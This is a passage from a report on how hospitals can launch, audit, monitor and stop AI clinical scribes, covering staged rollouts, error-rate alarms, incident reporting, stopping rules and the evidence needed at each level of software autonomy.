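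VA asked in August 2026 to extend its Oracle contract through 2031 because it said it needed the company until every medical centre had switched (Graham (2026), in *VA seeks to extend its Oracle health record contract through 2031*). Members of both parties in Congress objected to the size of the new contract, and Will (2026), in *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*, notes that this is VA's fourth attempt to modernise its records. A hospital becomes similarly dependent on an AI scribe when it gets rid of the alternative. Wisconsin saved money by giving up most of its paid virtual scribes, but that leaves it few to fall back on. Contract exit terms help, but they don't replace those scribes. A hospital should keep its old arrangements until the last stage of the launch is over.

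### A staged go-live

The plan below is for an invented hospital launching a scribe that drafts notes for review (level 2). The figures are starting points that the clinical safety officer should adjust.

| Stage | What happens | Test | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rehearsal | Staff act out 100 consultations in a test copy of the EHR. | Change charts during a recording, use two patients with the same name, cancel an appointment before filing, cut the network. | Any note reaches the wrong chart, or any delivery fails without a warning. |
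| 2. Silent run, two weeks | Ten clinicians record real visits with permission but write their notes as usual. No draft enters the record. | Reviewers compare drafts with recordings. | The drafts miss the pass marks the hospital set before the purchase. |
| 3. One clinic, four weeks | The same ten clinicians use the drafts. | Count notes every evening. Hold one surprise downtime drill. | A note goes into the wrong chart, a lost note stays lost past the next working day, or an error harms a patient. |
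| 4. Four different clinics, six weeks | Forty clinicians, including a noisy clinic and one that often uses interpreters. | Check approved notes from each clinic. Ask nurses, secretaries and general practitioners what has gone missing. | Serious errors exceed the limit in any one clinic, even if the average is fine. |
| 5. Everyone else | Waves of clinicians in random order. | Compare each wave with those still waiting. | Safety reports from the last wave are still open when the next is due. |

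Stages 2 to 4 take 12 weeks, which fits within the four months NHS England allows for a pilot. Stage 4 is the most likely to be cut when a project runs late, but it would catch what St. Olavs hospital in Norway missed. St. Olavs differed from the city services that had used the system before it, and the faults it shared with them were already on record.

In stage 3, ten clinicians who each write 48 notes a week would produce about 1,900 notes. The hospital would have an 85% chance of seeing at least one misfiled note if the software misfiled one in 1,000, but only a 17% chance if it misfiled one in 10,000, so the evening count should continue after the stage ends.

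Stopping after a single misfiled note lets the hospital find the cause, which matters even though clinicians also put notes in the wrong chart by hand. If a clinician picked the wrong name from a list, the hospital can compare the error with how often clinicians made it before the tool went live, and carry on. If the software attached the note to the wrong chart, it will do so again, and nobody should use it until the vendor has fixed the fault and the hospital has repeated the rehearsal.

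A hospital should name one clinician on each working day who can switch the tool off without asking a committee, and should agree beforehand that turning it back on takes more people than turning it off. In Norway, the people worried about safety and the people worried about the timetable sat on different boards, and the project put the timetable first. Each fault reported in one stage should have an owner and a date, and the next stage shouldn't begin while a serious fault is open. Under that rule, St. Olavs would have waited until the messages worked.

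### Where the comparison is weak

A hospital can switch off a scribe in an afternoon. Its clinicians wrote notes without one last year, and most could do so again tomorrow. Central Norway, by contrast, would need about seven years to change its EHR. A bad scribe launch is therefore far less dangerous than a bad EHR launch, which is a good argument against demanding the same amount of preparation for both. Spending a year introducing a tool that drafts letters would take more effort than the risk justifies.

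The Pittsburgh deaths are an especially poor guide to the risks of scribes. Clinicians there had to order drugs for very sick children through the ordering system, so every delay mattered within minutes. A scribe that only drafts notes doesn't delay treatment in that way, but a missing or wrong sentence can do harm later if another clinician relies on it.

The comparison becomes much closer once a documentation tool handles orders. The scribes from Epic and Oracle already queue or draft orders for the clinician to approve, and an approved order then goes through the same software as any other. A hospital turning on that function should test it as it would test an ordering system, by placing one order of each type to each location and confirming with the receiving department that it arrived. Tools that summarise the chart (level 3) can also repeat errors from an earlier transition, such as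 a medication list garbled in a move like Spokane's. A hospital that has just changed its EHR should therefore check the migrated data before a language model reads them.

The scribe's notes stay in patients' records after a hospital switches it off. If the hospital discovers in June that the scribe has been misfiling notes since March, it has to find three months of them, and other doctors may already have acted on some. It can do that only if every note the scribe drafts is labeled as the scribe's, with the version number, so the labeling has to be in place before the first live clinic.

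## Monitoring the tool and deciding when to stop it

A hospital tests one version of a scribe with a few clinicians, who probably know that someone is checking their notes. The software and the clinicians' habits both change after launch, so approval should have an end date, and the hospital needs evidence to decide whether to renew it.

### Why approval expires

At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a model update changed an AI scribe's drafts for the rheumatology department. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared notes from the 60 days before the update with notes from the 60 days after. The new drafts were more concise and had a different structure, and clinicians made fewer edits to reorganise them or cut irrelevant text. Many of the rheumatologists said the notes were better structured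 and more precise about medication.

The update was probably an improvement, but the study did not check the drafts against recordings to count errors, so it can't show whether the shorter drafts left out more. UCSF knew about this update, but Zhou and colleagues say that scribe updates are often unannounced, and Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three commercial scribes they tested. Even a hospital with a contractual right to notice should have its own way of detecting changes. It could first learn how much the scribe's drafts vary when nothing has changed, then run the same 20 test recordings through the scribe every week.

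Performance can also fall while the software stays the same. If a new drug is introduced, an older speech model may transcribe its name as one from its training data. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which performance degraded over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields. The study doesn't give a rate for scribes.

The way clinicians use the tool also changes. A doctor who read every draft closely in the first month may skim them by the sixth, and new staff may have missed the training. Someone may write a template that limits the plan to two lines, and colleagues may copy it. A new function, such as drafting orders, can move the tool to a higher level of access. If nobody has to decide by a set date whether to renew an approval, it continues, as it did at hospitals that kept the first sepsis model.

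### A monthly routine

No single measure is enough, because each can mislead in its own way.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit against recordings | Errors in drafts and signed notes, including omissions | A small sample misses moderate changes. |
| Share of notes with no edits, and with heavy edits | A sudden change in the drafts or in how clinicians review them | Fewer edits can mean better drafts or less reading. |
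| Time from opening a draft to signing it | Notes signed too quickly for anyone to have read them | A draft left open during a phone call looks like careful review. |
| Incident reports | Rare, serious errors and unexpected failures | No reports may mean that nobody noticed. |
| Results by patient group | Worse notes for some patients | Small groups supply few notes. |

For the audit, reviewers take a random sample of visits and compare the recording, untouched draft and signed note, as they did in the original test. They need to use the same written rules every month, or a change in their standards will look like a change in the tool. Slipping ten notes from an earlier audit into each batch would show whether their standards have changed.

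Taylor and colleagues, who ran the pilot at the University of California, Davis, recommend tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes. If clinicians make fewer edits and the audit finds no more errors in signed notes than before, the drafts have probably improved. If the audit finds more errors, clinicians may be missing more of them.

Review times also need careful interpretation. At the Swedish health provider that Sanmark and colleagues studied, clinicians spent a median of 93 seconds editing a note, and this did not fall significantly with continued use. That is mildly reassuring, but the figure excludes 138,196 notes with no recorded edits. Clinicians may have used those notes unchanged, corrected them later in the EHR or discarded them. A hospital that can link the scribe's logs to its EHR could find out what happened to such notes.

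As in the original test, the hospital should sample more heavily from small groups, such as patients who use an interpreter, and report their results separately. NHS England also wants hospitals to check whether any group of patients hesitates to seek care because of the scribe. An audit can't detect this, because patients who stay away have no notes.

Software can supplement the audit by checking every note. The method that Zhou and colleagues tested starts with as few as 30 normal notes. It predicts how newer notes will differ from these and keeps a score that rises when the next note fits the prediction and falls when it doesn't. It raises an alarm when the score passes a set limit, which controls how often false alarms occur. Versions that revised their predictions as notes arrived detected the UCSF update much faster than versions that tracked a fixed measure. The method can detect that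 the notes have changed, but people still have to judge whether they are worse.

### Independent data and deleted recordings

NHS England's guidance says that a hospital should collect and analyse its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer's data, and compare reported with observed performance. A vendor has a commercial interest in the result and may also be unable to supply the data. In the Davis pilot, the vendor could provide editing figures for only 960 of 7,545 individual notes because of technical problems, and for none in dermatology, endocrinology, or obstetrics and gynaecology.

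The vendor's data are still useful, because a vendor with hundreds of customers can spot an error that any one hospital would see once a year. The hospital should ask for those data and check them against its own.

Independent checking depends on recordings. Under NHS England's privacy guidance, a hospital could delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the note, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Hospitals have good reasons to delete them, since they contain intimate conversations and patients have a right to request copies. But if the woman from the knee clinic says in March that she mentioned her black stools in February, and the recording is gone, nobody can tell whether the scribe left the remark out or she never made it.

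A reasonable compromise is to keep all recordings for 30 days, move the audit sample to a restricted store and delete the rest. If someone reports an incident, the hospital should pause deletion for that visit. The hospital must then tell patients accurately how long it keeps recordings. NHS England suggests that clinicians tell patients the recording will be deleted once the notes have been checked, which would be false for any recording the hospital keeps longer.

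Some products, including the one in the Swedish study, never store audio. For these, the hospital can record a sample of visits itself, with permission, or use a method recommended in *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026). For one note in 20, the clinician writes a brief version before looking at the draft, then compares the two. A clinician with 48 visits a week would do this two or three times. At five minutes each, these checks would take about a quarter of the 48 minutes a week that the scribe saves in the business case for 100 clinicians. They can't catch anything the clinician forgot or misheard. For small practices, Ekstrom suggests pooling anonymised notes for trained reviewers to check centrally.

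### What 100 notes a month can show

Suppose a hospital's tests put the rate of serious errors at 2.5% of drafts, and it audits 100 drafts a month. If *p* is the true rate, the chance of finding exactly *k* drafts with a serious error is:

C(100, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(100 − *k*)

C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* drafts from 100. Adding the results for every *k* from 6 to 100 gives the chance that an alarm set at six will go off. At a rate of 2.5%, that chance is 4.0%, so there would be a false alarm about one month in 25. If an update doubled the rate to 5%, the alarm would have only a 38% chance of going off in a given month.

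If the rate doubled, the hospital would therefore wait an average of 2.6 months for the first alarm. The 100 clinicians in the business case write about 18,400 notes a month, so the higher rate would add about 460 seriously flawed drafts each month, or roughly 1,200 before the alarm. Larger samples shorten the wait. The costs below assume one reviewer, 20 minutes per note and $100 an hour.

| Drafts audited a month | Alarm at | False alarm in a normal month | Chance of catching a doubling in one month | Reviewer hours a year | Cost a year |
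|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 4% | 38% | 400 | $40,000 |
| 200 | 10 | 3% | 55% | 800 | $80,000 |
| 300 | 13 | 4% | 74% | 1,200 | $120,000 |
| 500 | 20 | 3% | 87% | 2,000 | $200,000 |

The business case included $20,000 a year for checking notes. Even the smallest audit here would cost twice that, and the extra cost would cancel the $20,000 gain the hospital expected from preventing one resignation. The largest audit would cost more than the licences.

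For most hospitals, 100 notes a month is probably a sensible compromise, with one note from each of 100 clinicians where possible. That would catch a rise in the error rate to 10% in its first month 94% of the time. To catch smaller rises, the hospital can also add up each quarter's results and set an alarm at 13 errors in 300 notes. This has a 74% chance of catching a doubling that lasts the whole quarter, and a 4% chance of a false alarm. Three separate monthly checks have a similar chance of catching it (77%), but an 11% chance of at least one false alarm.

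The starting error rate matters as much as the sample size. This example uses 2.5%, the share of drafts in the Davis pilot with a serious hallucination, but 5.3% had a serious error of some kind. A hospital that set its alarm at six errors when its normal rate was 5.3% would get a false alarm in 44% of months, and staff would soon ignore it. At that rate, the alarm should be set at ten errors, which gives false alarms in 4% of months and catches a doubling of the error rate 62% of the time. Each hospital should therefore set its alarm using its own test results.

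### Reporting incidents

NHS England tells hospitals to report concerns about a scribe that is a medical device through both the Yellow Card scheme and their own incident systems, which feed the national Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE) service.

When a scribe isn't a medical device, the main formal way to report a problem is through the hospital's own system and LFPSE. MHRA guidance doesn't cover these products. The hospital should also tell the supplier, and its contract should require the supplier to warn other customers using the same version. Each report should include the date, the software version if known, the draft, the signed note and the recording.

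Staff will report more errors if they can do so from the note itself. General practitioners and patients should also have an easy way to report errors, since they may be the first to notice one. After the supplier makes a fix, the hospital should measure the error again, as *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) recommends for a different kind of clinical AI tool.

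England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is investigating scribes partly because of weak incident reporting. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* reports signs that the systems for spotting and reporting AI incidents are too immature to give confidence that new risks will be found. The investigation covers acute hospital care for adults and will examine how scribes have contributed, or may contribute, to harm and who is accountable for their safety. HSSIB is still inviting evidence and expects to publish its report in summer 2027, so hospitals that buy scribes before then will have to design their own incident reporting.

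HSSIB's earlier *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* (2026) suggests that lessons may not spread on their own. It found that what hospitals learned about electronic prescribing software often travelled through informal networks, and that there was confusion about which national bodies were responsible for overseeing the software. The same could easily happen with scribes, which hospitals are adopting quickly and which often fall outside device law.

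### Asking clinicians to confirm their review

A hospital can require clinicians to formally state that they have reviewed each note before it enters the record. This makes review a separate step with a recorded name and time, and reminds clinicians that they are responsible for the draft. NHS England's privacy guidance suggests including a line in letters saying that a professional has reviewed the content, but that line isn't evidence of review if a template adds it automatically.

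The main risk is that clinicians will sign notes without reading them. Slides from a National Academies presentation describe a physician signing a note in five seconds between patients, and an attestation box would add only one click. A commentary in Medical Economics points out that more accurate scribes may make this worse. At the Davis rate, a doctor writing 16 notes per clinic day would get about one serious error a day. At a rate of 1%, the doctor would get one about every six clinic days and would have little reason to expect an error in any particular note.

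Attestation can also shift blame to clinicians. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) notes that clinicians are legally responsible for the accuracy of notes while vendors control updates. A signed statement gives clinicians no more time to read a note, but it strengthens the evidence against them if the note is wrong.

Asking clinicians to confirm specific items is probably better than asking them to confirm the whole note. The software could require them to confirm each new drug and dose, each allergy, and each statement that the patient does not have a condition. In the knee clinic, the doctor would have had to confirm "No history of stomach ulcer" separately. This would not have revealed that the note had left out the black stools, so it can't replace reading the note. The Swedish scribe instead enforces a review period before a clinician can transfer a note, but the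 clinician could wait it out without reading.

The hospital can test whether attestation works by requiring it in randomly chosen clinics and comparing the errors left in signed notes there with those in other clinics. If there is no difference, it should drop the requirement.

### Written stopping rules

A hospital should write its stopping rules before launch, because a year later many clinicians will depend on the tool. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, and a plan for returning to the previous version after a bad update. The rules below are for an invented hospital that audits 100 notes a month and has a normal serious-error rate of 2.5%.

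| Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The software files a note in the wrong chart, or an error in a draft contributes to serious harm. | Switch off the affected function the same day. | The clinician on duty for the tool |
| An audit finds six serious errors in a month or 13 in a quarter. | Look for a shared cause and audit 200 more notes within two weeks. | Clinical safety officer |
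| Those 200 notes contain ten or more serious errors. | Stop using the tool in the affected clinics, or everywhere if the cause is unclear. | Clinical safety officer |
| The test recordings show an unexplained change. | Ask the vendor what changed and repeat the local test. Pause use if the new drafts fail. | Clinical safety officer |
| A new function appears. | Keep it off until reviewers approve it. | Approval committee |
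| Nobody completes the audit for two months in a row. | Suspend use until the audits resume. | Clinical safety officer |
| Twelve months pass since approval. | Approval lapses unless the committee renews it. | Approval committee |

The rule about missed audits is strict because the National Academies slides describe monitoring dashboards that no one has the staff to act on. A hospital that can't spare 33 hours a month for the audit should use the scribe in fewer clinics.

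The clinical safety officer should not report to the executive who promised savings from the tool, and the vendor should not be able to veto a decision to stop it. Any clinician should be free to stop using the tool for their own patients. The hospital should restart the tool only when the cause of the problem is known, the tool has passed a test, and both the safety officer and the head of the affected clinic agree.

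When a hospital stops the tool, clinicians lose the time it saved them, and some may turn to unapproved tools. The hospital can limit this by stopping only what failed, such as one template or the use of the scribe in visits with an interpreter. If errors in the notes led to the stop, staff should search for the same errors in signed notes written since the last satisfactory audit, and tell the clinicians who may have relied on the affected notes.

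## How much evidence to require at each level of access

Monitoring finds errors only after they have entered patients' records, so a hospital also has to decide how much evidence to demand before it approves a tool. Demanding the same evidence for every tool would waste effort on dictation software and make automatic filing too easy to approve. Several groups have proposed matching the evidence to the risk, although none uses the five levels of access.

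### What the published proposals require

The most detailed scheme for hospitals comes from a large US health system and is described in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers there sort AI tools into low, moderate and high risk. About half of the tools pass a ten-question screen as low risk, and the rest get an in-depth review. Reviewers rate a tool as high risk if it automates documentation without human review in a way that could harm patients, or if it sends billing codes to an outside party without human involvement. A committee then allows the high-risk tool under stricter conditions, limits it to a pilot or research study, or refuses it. Reviewers also expect a local test unless the outside evidence is substantial or the tool's original setting closely resembles the hospital.

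One item on the checklist appears to make any tool that records people high risk. Taken literally, it puts a simple transcription tool in the same category as software that files notes by itself. The moderate-risk description, which covers documentation tools whose output people review, fits an ordinary scribe much better.

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, released in July 2026, is specific to scribes and lists measurements instead of risk categories. For example, blinded clinicians should rate the AI's summaries no worse than clinicians' own for completeness and correctness, within a margin the hospital sets beforehand. If transcription error rates differ by more than 10 percentage points between key groups of speakers, the tool should be fixed and retested.

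CHAI's figure for harmful errors is much too lenient. CHAI says that before launch, uncorrected drafts should have "materially" fewer than 3.0 potentially harmful errors per case, the average in a 2025 test of five products with simulated patients. A scribe that made one such error in every draft would pass, though CHAI calls its figures reference points, not pass marks. Two scribe vendors, Suki and Nabla, helped lead the group that wrote the framework, according to CHAI (2026).

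Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, match the tests to what the software may do. If it extracts or summarises information, they want testers to check that the output is complete and agrees with its source. If it makes recommendations, testers should also check its reasoning and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. If it is an agent, meaning that it plans several steps and uses other software, testers should check that it uses that software safely and leaves an audit trail. The paper's scale ends with agents that queue an order for a person to sign, so it doesn't cover level 5.

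In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue that software should have to qualify for each increase in autonomy. It would first flag problems, then make recommendations that people review, and eventually act by itself in a few narrow uses under continued supervision. They ask for "convincing confirmation" of safe behaviour before that last step, but leave each hospital to decide what counts as convincing. In *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment*, Hernandez-Boussard, Landman and colleagues (2025) propose a sequence modelled on drug trials, with phases for safety, efficacy and comparison with an existing standard.

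Reporting guidelines list what a study should disclose. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models, DECIDE-AI covers early clinical evaluations of decision support, and CONSORT-AI covers trials. A study can follow one of them and still be weak, according to *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer*. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that few addressed bias or the practical conditions of use. A hospital can ask a vendor to complete the relevant checklist for each study the vendor cites, then ask about any items left blank.

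### The evidence for each level

A bench test runs the software on prepared cases, outside patient care. A silent trial runs it in the real clinic with its output hidden from clinicians, which can reveal faults that a bench test misses. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* cites a prediction model whose AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in its first silent trial. After its developers fixed the faults, its AUC was 0.85 and 0.91 on later silent data. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that there is still no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial, so two vendors that both report one may have done very different things.

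In the table, a dagger (†) marks an inference that does not appear in any of the sources. Matching the sources' categories to the five levels is also an inference.

| Level | Bench test | Blinded comparison | Local silent trial | Controlled trial | Continuing audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transcribes | Word errors by accent and other groups (CHAI) | Not needed† | A few recordings in the noisiest rooms† | Not needed† | Word errors by group (CHAI) |
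| 2. Drafts from the conversation | Harmful errors per draft (CHAI) | No worse than clinicians' notes (CHAI) | Local test unless outside evidence is substantial (Wells and colleagues); silent† | Randomised or staggered rollout, to measure effects on communication (Ekstrom) | Safety review after any potentially harmful error in a signed note (CHAI) |
| 3. Drafts from the record | Completeness and agreement with the source (Ye and colleagues) | No worse than clinicians' summaries (CHAI) | Yes, with the essential facts listed beforehand† | Only where clinicians would otherwise write the summary themselves† | Omitted facts, with extra checks on drug changes† |
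| 4. Suggests diagnoses or treatment | Reasoning, and confidence that matches accuracy (Ye and colleagues) | Suggestions against specialists' decisions† | Yes (*Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery*) | Comparison with an existing standard (Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues) | A check on each risk the reviewers identified (Wells and colleagues) |
| 5. Files or orders without review | Safe use of other software, as for agents with sign-off† | Unreviewed notes against signed ones† | Yes, for months† | Pilot or study, if the committee allows it (Wells and colleagues); randomised† | Continued supervision (Zabolotnii and colleagues); daily sample† |

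Level 5 has the most daggers because hardly anyone has studied it. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* counted 103 published studies that used standard test sets, 38 that used simulations, 30 that used past patient data, and only six that were pilot deployments.

### The argument for a low bar at levels 1 to 3

People who favour a low bar for evidence argue that a clinician reviews every draft and that this review catches serious errors. They add that without the tool, tired clinicians write notes late in the evening, and those notes contain errors too. In their view, hospitals never required trials before letting doctors type notes, so they shouldn't require them for a first draft.

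Hospitals buy scribes mainly to save time, and careful review of every draft uses up much of that time. Zabolotnii and colleagues cite research showing that physicians still have to check a good draft, because they are accountable for all of it. The business case for 100 clinicians assumes that each one reviews 16 notes in ten minutes per clinic day, or about 38 seconds a note. At 93 seconds a note, the median editing time at the Swedish provider, review would take about 25 of the 26 minutes that the scribe saves. A hospital that relies on review for safety should therefore calculate its savings with realistic review times.

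Review catches many errors, but some kinds more reliably than others. Doctors in the children's emergency department caught most unsupported additions but missed most wrongly expanded abbreviations. A wrong draft may also make a clinician's judgement worse. Ekstrom cites a study of prescribing software in which clinicians abandoned a correct initial decision in about 5% of cases after the software gave wrong advice. Nobody knows whether a wrong note has the same effect.

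The strongest part of the argument is that clinicians' own notes also contain errors. Ekstrom says researchers should compare AI notes with the manual notes they replace, not only with a perfect transcript. That comparison could favor either kind of note. At the rate in the Davis pilot, 53 of every 1,000 AI drafts would contain a serious error. If the same doctors' own notes contained 20 per 1,000, doctors would have to miss less than about 38% of the errors in the drafts for the scribe to leave fewer in the record. Nobody seems to have measured the error rates of AI drafts and doctors' own notes in the same clinic.

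The argument for requiring little evidence is sound at level 1, where the software adds no conclusions of its own. It mostly holds at level 2, where the doctor was in the room, as long as the hospital checks signed notes as well as drafts. At level 3, whether it holds depends on what the summary replaces. An imperfect summary of nine years of records is probably better than nothing if the doctor would never have opened them, but an AI draft of a discharge summary has to be as good as the doctor's if the doctor would have written a careful one.

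### The argument for a higher bar

A stricter standard for software than for doctors is justified because software can repeat one mistake on a much larger scale. A doctor who confuses two drug names affects their own patients, while a documentation tool that does so can affect patients at every hospital using that version. Clinicians also copy errors forward in the record, and later handoffs, billing codes and legal cases rely on them, but this is equally true of errors that doctors type, so it doesn't justify the stricter standard by itself.

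Other software also reads the record now. In a test described by Digital Health Insights, researchers gave a scribe they had built impossible laboratory values, such as negative potassium. The scribe kept them in 60% of cases and sometimes "corrected" them without explanation. Commercial products may do better, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a summary tool will filter out a scribe's mistakes. The evidence a hospital needs for a level 2 tool therefore depends on what other software it runs. Before turning on chart summaries, the hospital can plant known errors in scribe notes in a test record and count how many the summaries repeat.

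Supporters of a higher bar also object that clinicians are responsible for software they can't inspect, and the Royal College of Physicians made a similar complaint about the MHRA guidance. For example, BMJ Group reports experts' concern about lossy compression, in which a scribe discards sound it treats as unimportant before transcribing the rest, so a doctor reading the draft can't tell what is missing.

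Doctors can't inspect the inside of an MRI scanner either, and few people think they should. They rely on someone else to test it. If a scribe isn't a medical device, nobody outside the vendor has to test it before it reaches the hospital. That is a strong reason for independent testing, but a weak reason to make each doctor or small hospital do more testing.

### Whether hospitals need randomised trials

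Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir, the NICE adviser, said there is often a "false dichotomy" that HTA bodies require randomised trials before recommending a product, according to Medtech Insight. She was speaking about AI products in general, many of which researchers can check against a known right answer.

Another practical objection is that the product may change before the trial ends. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* describes how Canvas Medical, an EHR company, tested seven versions of its scribe on the same 823 cases. The median score stayed near 84% for four versions, then rose to about 95% in the fifth, when the company switched to newer language models. A trial of the fourth version would have provided little evidence about how well the fifth worked.

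Supporters of trials can reply that researchers have run scribe trials within months. The UCLA trial took two months, and CHAI cites 24 weeks of results from Wisconsin with no detected drift. However, *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* reports that the Wisconsin team, in preparing for the trial, looked for drift in time spent in notes, work outside working hours and how often clinicians used the scribe. If the trial relied on the same measures, it showed that the time savings lasted, but not that the notes stayed accurate.

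A trial is also a poor way to find rare errors. If 1% of signed notes contained a serious error with one method and 0.5% with another, researchers would need about 4,700 notes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking all of those notes against recordings, at 20 minutes each, would take more than 3,000 hours. Trials are much better at measuring time, burnout or whether a suggestion changes treatment.

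A hospital can reasonably approve a tool at levels 1 to 3 without a randomised trial of its own. At levels 4 and 5 the software affects patients more directly, and checking its output against correct answers may not show how it performs in practice. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists in a large study of past images, then failed in clinics in Thailand because of poor lighting and slow internet connections.

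The same review covers adaptive platform trials, which suit software that keeps changing. Products or versions share a control group and can enter or leave while the trial continues. A hospital could similarly withhold the new function from a few randomly chosen clinics and compare them with the others after each update.

### The cost of delay and the burden on small hospitals

In the business case, 100 clinicians save 3,680 hours a year, so a six-month delay loses them 1,840 hours. Two reviewers can check 300 notes in 200 hours. Because a large hospital loses far more time by waiting than it spends on testing, it should start the test early and set a date for the decision, but it should not cut the test short. Clinicians quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* said their hospitals' trial periods left too little time to assess the scribes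 before managers decided.

A rural hospital with eight clinicians would save about 294 hours a year, so the same test would use up two-thirds of the first year's savings. Biro, Pines and colleagues write in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (2026) that internal testing may not be possible for most US health care organisations. Those that can't test would have to rely on results from academic centres and vendors. Two of the five authors work for Suki, which would benefit if hospitals trusted vendors' results. But Biro and colleagues also insist on pilots in live clinics, because simulations and demonstrations can't show how a tool fits local work.

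Hospitals outside universities can still run useful comparisons. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* describes a non-academic health system that expected a well-established vendor to suit it best, then found in its own clinical tests that a lesser-known one did better.

### One test for many buyers

One body could run the bench test for many hospitals, and the Veterans Health Administration has shown how this could work. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* describes a three-day test at the agency's simulation centre in February 2025, in which 16 specialists saw actors playing patients while two scribes recorded each visit simultaneously. Some visits included a translator, a family member or noisy interruptions. Because both scribes recorded the same conversations, differences between the notes came from the products.

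Canvas Medical's figures give a rough idea of what shared testing would cost. Its clinicians spent 919 hours, including training, writing scoring criteria for the 823 cases. After that, generating and scoring the notes for each new version cost about $3,600. If a shared body paid clinicians $100 an hour and tested 20 products four times a year, it would spend $91,900 once and $288,000 a year. Split among 200 hospitals, that is about $460 each at the start and $1,440 a year. A hospital testing on its own pays $20,000 to check 300 notes from one version. The real cost of shared testing would be higher, because the body would need staff, new cases and people to look for the omissions that automated scoring misses. Even at five times the price, each hospital would pay less than it would for a single test of its own.

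The body would have to keep its recordings secret and replace some of them each round, or vendors would tune their products to the test. It would also need to be independent. According to ICT&health's *Twelve US health systems join forces to test diagnostic AI at scale*, the twelve systems are pooling their tests, with first findings due in 2027, but a vendor, Aidoc, supplies the technical infrastructure. CHAI once planned "assurance labs" that would publish report cards on AI tools in a national registry, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The nonprofit teaming up with Mayo on AI transparency*.

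Hospitals or governments should therefore pay for the testing, and vendors should have to let the body publish results under each product's name. The VHA could not do this when it compared eleven scribes.

Each hospital would still need some local evidence, but with a good shared result it could check perhaps 50 of its own notes instead of 300. Checking 50 notes would take two reviewers about 33 hours, which even the rural hospital with eight clinicians could manage. A sample of that size is enough to catch a local fault affecting one note in 20, but not a much rarer one.

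### Two invented bids

A hospital with 100 clinicians receives two bids from the same vendor. One is for a scribe that drafts clinic notes for review (level 2). The other is for the same scribe with automatic filing (level 5), in which an AI checker reads each draft and the software files it unless the checker flags a problem.

| Evidence | Level 2 bid | Level 5 bid |
|---|---|---|
| Bench test | 400 recorded consultations, with serious errors in 2% of drafts. No results by accent. | The same results. The checker agreed with the vendor's doctors on 95% of drafts. |
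| Blinded comparison | None | None |
| Local silent trial | Offered | Offered, for two weeks |
| Controlled trial | Two months at another hospital, with less time spent on notes | None without clinician review |
| Continuing audit | The hospital keeps recordings and drafts | The vendor's dashboard only |

The level 2 bid has nearly enough evidence. The hospital should ask for results by accent and run a silent trial of 300 notes, mixing in its clinicians' ordinary notes to supply the missing blinded comparison. The hospital doesn't need to run its own randomised trial before approval. If the scribe meets the pass marks, the hospital can approve it for a year.

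The level 5 bid is much weaker. The 95% agreement is almost no evidence that the checker works, because a checker that approved every draft would agree with the doctors 98% of the time if only 2% of drafts had a serious error. The hospital needs to know what share of the drafts with serious errors the checker catches. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) puts AI graders whose output may directly influence patient care in its highest risk tier and calls for prospective assessment of them in real clinical settings.

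Automatic filing would save the ten minutes each clinician spends on review per clinic day, or 2,300 hours a year in total. The clinicians write about 220,800 notes a year. At a serious error rate of 2%, about 4,400 drafts would contain one. If clinicians reviewed the drafts and missed a fifth of these errors, about 880 flawed notes would reach the record. Suppose instead that notes are filed automatically, half of the errors are omissions, and the checker catches 37% of those, like the best method Fox and colleagues tested, and 90% of the rest. About 1,610 flawed notes would then reach the record, or roughly one more for every three hours saved.

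The hospital should refuse automatic filing for now and offer the vendor a longer silent trial, in which the software marks the drafts it would have filed while clinicians continue to review everything. Signed notes in this example have about four serious errors per 1,000. To be 95% confident that the marked drafts are no worse, reviewers would need to read about 750 of them and find no serious error, which would take one person 250 hours. The vendor should pay for this because it is proposing to remove the review.

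If the drafts pass, the hospital could allow automatic filing in randomly chosen clinics for one narrow use, such as repeat blood pressure checks with no change in treatment. A British hospital would first have to settle the software's status as a medical device.
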